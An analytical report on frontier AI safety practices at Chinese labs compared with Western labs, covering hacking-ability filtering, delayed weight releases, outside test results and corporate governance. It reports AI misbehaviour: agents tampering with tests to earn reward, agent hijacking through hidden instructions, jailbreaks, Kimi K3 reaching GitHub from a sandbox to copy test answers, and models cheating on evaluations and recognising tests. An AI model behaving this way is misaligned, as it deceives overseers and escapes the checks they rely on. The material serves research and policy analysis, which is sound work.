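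The limited effect is not surprising, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more reinforcement learning, and filtering that later training could not remove what K3 had already learned. General programming skill also helps with hacking, since both require understanding how software works and where it can fail. Moonshot published the two scores, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they don't have the internal test or the unfiltered model.

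Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so the permitted level of danger rises whenever another developer releases a model that is better at hacking. The best models from US institutes and companies were well ahead of K3 at hacking in July, so Moonshot could probably release a model much better at hacking than K3 without breaking the rule.

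### Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Zhipu let customers use GLM-5.3 on its servers before publishing the weights. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had developed faster than it expected.

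Zhipu publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI believed it was the first Chinese laboratory to do so, ChinaTechNews reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). During the delay, Zhipu tested the model with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

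Zhipu said it screened risky requests, monitored what the model was doing and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy, and researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, considered even that weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

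Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after its announcement. The tests may have found no serious problem, or Zhipu may have already decided to publish. Zhipu does not appear to have said what result would have made it wait longer, although it had promised to define such a threshold in advance when it signed the Seoul commitments.

The licence also requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams, and exempts almost everyone else. The revenue threshold is 500 times the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. Zhipu doesn't require this review for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. It published that version under the MIT licence, which lets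 people do almost anything with the model.

The delay may still have been useful, because it gave the partners two weeks to look for flaws in important software before criminals could run the model privately. It also set a precedent that Zhipu and its competitors will find awkward to ignore when they release a more dangerous model.

### DeepSeek studies agents that cheat

By mid-October 2026 DeepSeek had published a paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, on untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents. Concordia AI lists it under agentic reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests could change the tests so that any program passes, instead of writing a correct one.

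Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and the only one that passes has tampered with the tests. The method DeepSeek used for R1 subtracts the average score (0.0625) from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.24). This gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.3. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat next time, and an automatic scorer that checks only the test result can't detect the tampering.

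DeepSeek has a commercial reason to study this, because customers don't want an agent that pretends to have finished its work. But the research is also relevant to loss of control, because an agent that learns to get around its tests may also learn to get around human supervision, and stronger agents will have more ways to do so. Outsiders can test DeepSeek's published models for cheating, but they can't watch the training runs in which it begins.

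The safety framework DeepSeek published in December is closer to what companies promised in Seoul, although DeepSeek never signed those commitments. But its rule on withholding weights applies only to models at the global frontier, so it would probably not cover a model that trailed the frontier by several months, as V4 did. DeepSeek also decides for itself whether it has shown a large enough margin of safety.

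DeepSeek's rule, like Moonshot's aim concerning hacking ability, depends on what other models can already do. The argument for such rules is that publishing a model adds little danger if criminals can already use an equally capable one. This is convincing when the other model also has open weights, but much weaker when it is closed, because an equally capable open model would give criminals the same ability without the developer's controls.

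### What founders and research heads have said

The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have said little in public about catastrophic risk. The clearest Chinese warnings come from academics and people connected with state-backed laboratories. In September 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, the first chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, joined Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and foreign experts in asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies, as Zhang and colleagues report.

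Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° law", after the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. At WAIC in July 2026 he presented a way to test models and agents, including how they use tools, throughout development.

Company leaders talk more about what advanced AI could achieve. Alibaba's Eddie Wu described self-improving AI that surpasses humans as a goal. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, expressed optimism about the technology but pessimism about its effect on society. Chen was mainly concerned that AI would take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and proposed that technology companies warn the public about the jobs at risk.

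Chinese developers' idea of AGI may partly explain why they say so little about losing control of it. Graylin and colleagues found that these developers usually use the term to mean AI that is "smart enough to do human work". People who think of AGI as a capable worker will naturally worry about jobs before they worry about a system that resists being switched off.

However, founders' silence on safety is weak evidence of what they believe. Liang rarely speaks in public about anything, and Chinese executives have good reasons to avoid a subject until they know what the government thinks. President Xi Jinping addressed AI safety in his opening speech at WAIC 2026, and one leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". The speech may make it easier for executives to discuss the subject.

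### Do the laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance?

Graylin and colleagues reported from the conference that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Developers already found the existing rules burdensome and paid little attention to loss of control. Triolo was more positive, describing a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo's evidence came largely from research institutes, while Graylin and colleagues were describing companies.

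The finding about companies is based on private conversations with people the report does not name. It dates from July 2026, before any of the four companies' main measures. No Chinese law required Zhipu to delay releasing its weights or Moonshot to remove useful training data. Moonshot also accepted a lower score on a skill that customers would pay for, which seems to go beyond ordinary compliance.

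But the companies may have been preparing for rules they expected. The commerce ministry had reportedly discussed limits on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu by early July, and the draft export controls came out about a week before K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft was published, but it could already have known that officials were worried about hacking.

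Commercial motives also played a part. Seed's recruitment post said that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could use its models on a large scale. Zhipu was turning GLM-5.3's hacking ability into a security product while warning about that ability. These motives suggest that companies will do most about risks that customers and officials already notice, though they do not make the measures less useful.

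Graylin and colleagues' description is therefore out of date for misuse, especially hacking, where companies now take steps that no rule requires. It still seems broadly right for loss of control. The main exceptions are DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat and Seed's new department, which had only just begun hiring.

### Does a shortage of chips limit safety testing?

Several people told Graylin and colleagues that a lab with too few chips is more likely to cut corners on safety, and that the United States would allow China more computing power if it really cared about safety. The people who said this have an interest in the argument, since Chinese contacts asked for relief from US sanctions and export-control lists more often than for anything else.

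Running tests costs little compared with developing a model. A typical benchmark task on Zhipu's models costs about 20 cents, so a million of them would cost about $200,000. Long tests, in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a simulated network, cost far more, but even at $50 each, 10,000 would cost $500,000. Together, these tests would cost about 0.2 per cent of the $317 million that Zhipu spent on research in the first half of 2026.

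The companies' argument is stronger for safety research. To test whether its filtering worked, Moonshot had to train a version of K3.1 Pro without it, on chips it could have used for its next model. Researchers who want to compare several ways of making a large model safer may need a training run for each. Seed's promise to give its safety team as much computing capacity as its frontier-model teams could therefore make a real difference if the company keeps it.

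A lack of chips does not explain why companies publish so little. DeepSeek reportedly had enough computing power to test its models for self-replication and hacking, but kept the results private. Zhipu would have needed no extra chips to announce in advance which test result would stop it from publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

Extra chips would not necessarily go to safety either. ByteDance has far more money for computing than Zhipu or Moonshot, yet Seed created its safety department only in October 2026, two months after Zhipu delayed releasing its weights. Chinese developers are competing with one another and trying to catch up with US laboratories, so they would probably use most of any new supply to train larger models unless a rule or public commitment reserved computing power for safety.

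## What do outside tests show about their models?

Outside testers have found that the best Chinese models are several months behind the best US ones at hacking. In most tests that covered both countries, the Chinese models also had weaker safeguards. Ability and refusals are separate, because a very capable model may still refuse every dangerous request. An open-weight model's good score may also not apply to a copy that someone has modified.

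### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI runs the first Chinese platform for monitoring catastrophic risks from AI models. Its first report, summarised in Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered the third quarter of 2025. It compared models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

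In each area, a model gets a capability score for dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score based on tests such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. If a new version knows far more about dangerous viruses but refuses the same share of questions about them, its safety score stays the same and its Risk Index goes up. Concordia AI found roughly this pattern in reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

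Over the year, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. One careless developer can raise the highest score while the others improve, so the results for each model family are more useful. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in every area. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then less risky in the three misuse areas, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, so the results did not divide neatly by country.

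In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety had stagnated for loss of control. Misuse is easier to work on because a developer can collect harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, whereas loss of control is hard even to measure. Concordia's first report used honesty as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. On its honesty test, 30 per cent of models scored below 50 points and only four scored above 80.

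Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. It then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had found rises of only 17 to 50 per cent. The new version's method may explain part of the larger increase, but models' hacking abilities also improved unusually fast in spring 2026. The platform covers developers in several countries, so the finding is not specifically about Chinese models.

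Concordia AI co-wrote the risk framework that it and Shanghai AI Laboratory want developers to adopt, so it has an interest in showing that such rules are needed. Its finding that GPT and Claude models were consistently low-risk is more credible because Concordia is based in Beijing.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also tests models. Companies register for its assessments and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

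### How good are the models at hacking?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI used two main tests:

- **ExploitBench**, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can.
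- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The US average on ExploitBench in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
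| Average steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, in 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 |

K3's one complete attack matters as much as its average. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms and a deliberate route through it, so K3 would probably do worse against a company that watches its systems. The institutes also called their results preliminary because how K3 was hosted limited the tests they could run.

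AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open and closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking at the time. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones overall, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

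The lag could widen again. The US models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched came out by February 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came later and showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Three months after those jumps, K3 was still well short of the leading US models.

The Chinese models' lower prices partly make up for their weaker skills. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds, but not when it lacks a skill the attack requires.

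In all these comparisons, the government testers measured the US models' full ability by using versions without some of the safeguards that ordinary customers face. They did not remove K3's safeguards, but those safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference between what a criminal can get from K3 and from a public US model may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome because it is part of the Commerce Department, which runs export controls on Chinese companies. But it publishes its methods and reports results that favour Chinese models, and AISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2.

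### How often do the models refuse?

Whether a model helps with hacking depends heavily on how someone asks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. Published tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve the same kind of work without an openly malicious purpose.

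GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows weaker refusals but not necessarily more dangerous knowledge. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so the tests did not cover any filters Zhipu may add to its online service.

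CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. None of the publicly known attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed US ones.

DeepSeek's earlier models did much worse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on the May 2025 version of R1 were on average 12 times more likely than US models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, that version answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

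Remler repeated the 12-fold figure in June 2026, applying it to DeepSeek-based agents in general. The figure probably comes from CAISI's test, and DeepSeek had released several newer models by then, including a preview of V4. The ratio also doesn't show how often either model is hijacked. A 12-fold difference could mean rates of 12 per cent and 1 per cent, or 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

#### Chat and agent tests in the K2-Horizon paper

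*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, mainly presents the team's own models. For comparison, the team gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 88 sets of safety questions and collected more than 16,000 answers from each. In conversation, each refused most harmful requests, including 96 per cent of harmful questions about the United Arab Emirates.

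The team then ran these models and GLM-5.2 as agents, with access to files, a browser and other tools. It gave them 254 harmful tasks and 57 ordinary ones. The first three rows of the table show the share of harmful tasks in which the model gave no meaningful help.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 254 harmful tasks | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
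| Direct requests (194) | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Instructions hidden in files or web pages (40) | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed (57) | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

K3 gave meaningful help with about a third of the harmful tasks, although it was much more cautious in conversation. The paper describes K2-Horizon's failures as "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to dangerous words but often misses danger in the actions it takes. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, since the model refused openly malicious requests but wrote attacks when the task looked like technical work.

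GLM-5.2's 16-task lead over K3 could be chance, because each model tried each task only once. Its 33-task lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash is less likely to be. An older OpenAI model graded most of the agents' work. No attacker adapted to the agents' defences, so real attacks might succeed more often. The tests also did not cover deception or help with weapons of mass destruction.

There is little sign that the Abu Dhabi team biased the tests in its own favour. It competes with the companies it tested, but its own model had the lowest overall safety score of the four. The team didn't include any US models in these tests, so the results can't show whether Claude or GPT would have done better.

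The hijacking results from CAISI and the K2-Horizon paper seem to conflict. Known attacks never worked on GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test, but the model gave meaningful help with hidden instructions in 45 per cent of the K2-Horizon tasks. The tests used different attacks and tools, so a company that uses GLM-5.2 as an agent should not rely on either rate.

### The CNAS assessment

Remler's report for CNAS combines technical tests with an argument about the Chinese state. Remler concludes that Chinese models "can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations", and that they align more closely with Communist Party ideology with each release. He argues that the most serious risks come from China's political system, because the party can require companies to help its security services.

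These claims need different kinds of evidence. The hacking tests support the first claim, but they support it even more strongly for US models. Censorship tests are relevant to the second. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it heavily censored in Chinese. But censorship is a poor guide to misuse risk, because a model can avoid political questions and still help with a cyberattack. No test of a model can show how the Chinese government would use its legal powers over the company that made it.

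Remler also argues that governments should ask what a Chinese model can do, not how far it trails a US one. This makes sense for potential victims, since a company whose network K3 can break into is no safer just because a US model would do it more reliably. But the lag still matters to defenders, who can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become freely available.

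CNAS works on US competition with China, and Remler previously worked on AI policy at the State Department. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that also funds AI safety work, supported the report. The report mainly recommends faster testing, with a risk assessment published within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments by June 2026, all late. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government.

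### Did Kimi K3 break out of a test?

In August 2026 Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity start-up, said that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model off the internet. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that K3 found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the answers instead of solving the problems.

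Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* describes the sandbox as developed by the British institute, AISI. AISI called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because Inspect, its free software for such tests, leaves users to set up their own containment. Both had reputations to protect, but neither disputes that the environment allowed connections to GitHub. K3 used an opening that should not have existed, and it did not attack anyone.

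Evidence on US models casts doubt on a suggestion by Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, that K3 lacked the internal restraints of other models. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) notes that in earlier incidents US models hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which is much more serious than copying answers from a public site.

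An audit by Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested, so its behaviour in any test may differ from its behaviour in ordinary use. Its rate of misbehaviour also varied several-fold with the settings. The auditors found that some refusals came from the company hosting K3 and not from the model itself, so another host could get different results.

### Do safeguards survive open release?

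AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans stop working once a developer gives up control over access to a model, and that users can often reverse the refusal training that remains.

CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it treats its results as the least that a determined person could get from the model. This matters little for hacking, because GLM-5.2 and K3 helped with it in their original form. It matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions. Someone who removed those refusals could get whatever the model knows, which may be more than CAISI's refusal test suggests.

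Concordia AI's first report found open and closed models about equally safe overall, except in biology, where open models did worse. The same distinction explains this surprising result, because the report compared models as their developers released them, before anyone had altered the open ones.

Closed models' safeguards also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when given ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model can notice an attack and respond, whereas a criminal with a private copy of an open model can keep trying unobserved.

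Open models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, considers this benefit overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its computer systems. If open models stay only four to seven months behind closed ones, many hospitals will still be running vulnerable software when criminals get the abilities of today's best closed models.

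## How do they compare with Western labs in control and openness?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to put the company's mission before profit. Google DeepMind has no such body, and neither does any Chinese developer, as far as is publicly known. The three Western labs publish much more about the risks of their models than the Chinese companies do, but most of the Chinese companies publish their models. In both countries, founders and managers hold most of the practical power, and governments have done more to restrain them than any trust or foundation has.

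| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Body meant to put safety before profit | Money | What it publishes about risk | Weights of its best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, most of which a trust elects | Long-Term Benefit Trust | $131 billion on hand (October 2026) | Safety framework, test results, whistleblowing policy | Closed |
| OpenAI | The board, which a foundation appoints | OpenAI Foundation | $122 billion of investment promised (March 2026) | Safety framework, test results, whistleblowing policy | Closed; some smaller models open |
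| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | None independent of Alphabet | Alphabet's profits | Safety framework, test results | Closed; some smaller models open |
| DeepSeek | Only Liang Wenfeng, in practice | None known | $23 billion raised in 2026 | Safety framework (December 2026), some research | Open so far |
| Moonshot AI | Not public | None known | Over $5.5 billion raised by September 2026 | Some hacking scores | Open |
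| Zhipu | The board; no shareholder has a majority | None known | $4 billion share sale (July 2026) | Some hacking scores | Open after a two-week delay |
| MiniMax | Only Yan Junjie, in practice | None known | About $3.3 billion (mid-2026) | No framework found | Usually open |
| Alibaba | The board; senior managers nominate most of it | None known | $53 billion for cloud and AI over three years | Some test results, no framework found | Closed; many others open |
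| ByteDance | The board; Zhang Yiming reportedly has most votes | None known | $70 billion of capital spending considered for 2026 | No framework found | Closed; some smaller models open |

The gap in money between Chinese and Western labs is enormous, although the sums are not directly comparable because some are cash, some are new investment and some are budgets that also pay for other businesses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, more than ten times DeepSeek's value in November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. That is about $183 million a day, which is more than Zhipu earned in the whole first half of the year.

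Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it holds. It needs growing revenue to pay for this, so a long delay to a new model would be very expensive. A body that puts safety first has to work against that pressure, whatever its formal powers.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes two special shares that decide who controls the company:

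- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- **Class F** will belong to a company owned by the seven co-founders, who receive it just before the stock-market listing is completed. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

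Neither share entitles its holder to any of the profits. Public investors will buy Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to dismiss him, or replace directors who refused. The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

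The trust also lacked a majority on the board in autumn 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven board seats on 7 October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four had been empty since May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

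When Anthropic filed, the trust had one vacancy and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS. (CNAS published Remler's critical report on Chinese models, which compete with Anthropic's.) None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

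Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes even if they own very little of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, which suggests that together they own roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic. If they give away 80 per cent of that, as they have pledged to, they will own about 2 per cent. Yan controls MiniMax through a much larger stake.

However, Anthropic's founders have to act together. If most of them can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. No such conditions are known to limit Liang's votes at DeepSeek.

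The trust can also be overruled. In June 2026, Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* relayed an argument from Harvard Law School that investors could override the company's mission. The October filing moved much of that power away from investors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees agree. This protects the company from shareholders who want quick profits, but not from founders who change their minds about safety.

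### OpenAI's foundation and DeepMind's parent

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a business to raise money. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed all the business's directors and can remove them at any time. This gives it a more direct route to dismissing the chief executive than Anthropic's trust has. The foundation owned about 26 per cent of the business after the reorganisation, so it also gains when the business does well.

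The OpenAI Foundation has a safety and security committee that can require changes to a model or halt its release. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. But the foundation and the business have largely the same directors, so a director who has just approved a sales plan may be reluctant to halt the model it depends on.

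DeepMind has no comparable protection. After Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent, can replace DeepMind's leaders as it can those of any other division. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes.

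The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine companies, found it unclear whether anyone at DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. In this respect DeepMind is more like ByteDance's Seed or Alibaba's Qwen team than Anthropic.

### Does any Chinese developer have an equivalent?

No Chinese developer is known to have given an outside body the power to choose its directors or stop a release for safety reasons. The Future of Life Institute's entries on company structure describe DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's safety framework depend on the people who run those companies.

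Chinese company law requires companies to consider consumers, employees and the public interest. This resembles the duty of an American public benefit corporation, but it is general, and the law creates no role like a trustee's to enforce it. The independent directors at Zhipu and MiniMax are there mainly to protect shareholders.

Zhipu's chief executive may be easier for ordinary shareholders to remove than Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman, because each of its shares has one vote and nobody holds a majority. That makes Zhipu more accountable to investors, but those who had paid a high price for its shares would be more likely to object if it delayed a model than if it released a dangerous one.

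The Chinese state is the outside body with real power over founders. In November 2020, regulators halted the $37 billion listing of the payments company Ant Group, days after Jack Ma, who controlled it, publicly criticised them. Ma gave up control in 2023. No Western trust has shown comparable power. But officials use this power for the government's purposes, which include economic growth and political control as well as safety.

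### Have the Western bodies ever constrained their companies?

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its employees and investors.

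OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general and a public campaign by former employees and others. Public officials therefore played a large part in keeping the non-profit in control.

There is no public case of Anthropic's trust removing a director or blocking a release. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of its hacking ability, but nothing published suggests that the trust made it do so. Directors can influence managers privately, so the lack of a public dispute doesn't prove that the trust has had no effect.

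The US government, like China's, can stop a company quickly without controlling any of its shares. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The trust also did not stop Anthropic from weakening its best-known safety promise. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company, quotes the original policy as saying its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more powerful faster than safeguards improved. Some employees reportedly compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied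 to the mast to resist the sirens.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework also allows for changes if competitors take fewer precautions, and Google DeepMind has in effect given up the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

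The argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company makes its precautions depend on what the others do, each can cite the least careful competitor as a reason to do less. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's rules on releasing weights have the same weakness.

The reviewers had other complaints about the Western labs. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and some outside testing of its models finished only after employees had been using them widely. No company in the index had run controlled trials on its current flagship model to measure how much the model would help people do serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also reversed earlier bans on military work.

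### Open models and open information about risk

Chinese developers are generally more open about how their models work. Moonshot described the design of Kimi K3 in detail, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their best models have. Open weights also let outsiders such as CAISI test a model without the developer's permission.

But weights don't show what the developer found in its own tests, whether employees raised concerns or who decided that the model was ready. The Western labs publish more about this, though they choose what to include. A government worried about misuse would probably find closed weights with detailed risk reports more useful than open weights with less detailed ones. Researchers who distrust the developer's account may prefer the model itself.

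### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas:

- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders run or check them.
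- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds and decides what to do.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models, incidents and political lobbying.

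The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both a D−, and DeepSeek got an F with 0.47. Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D in the previous edition. The index did not cover Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance.

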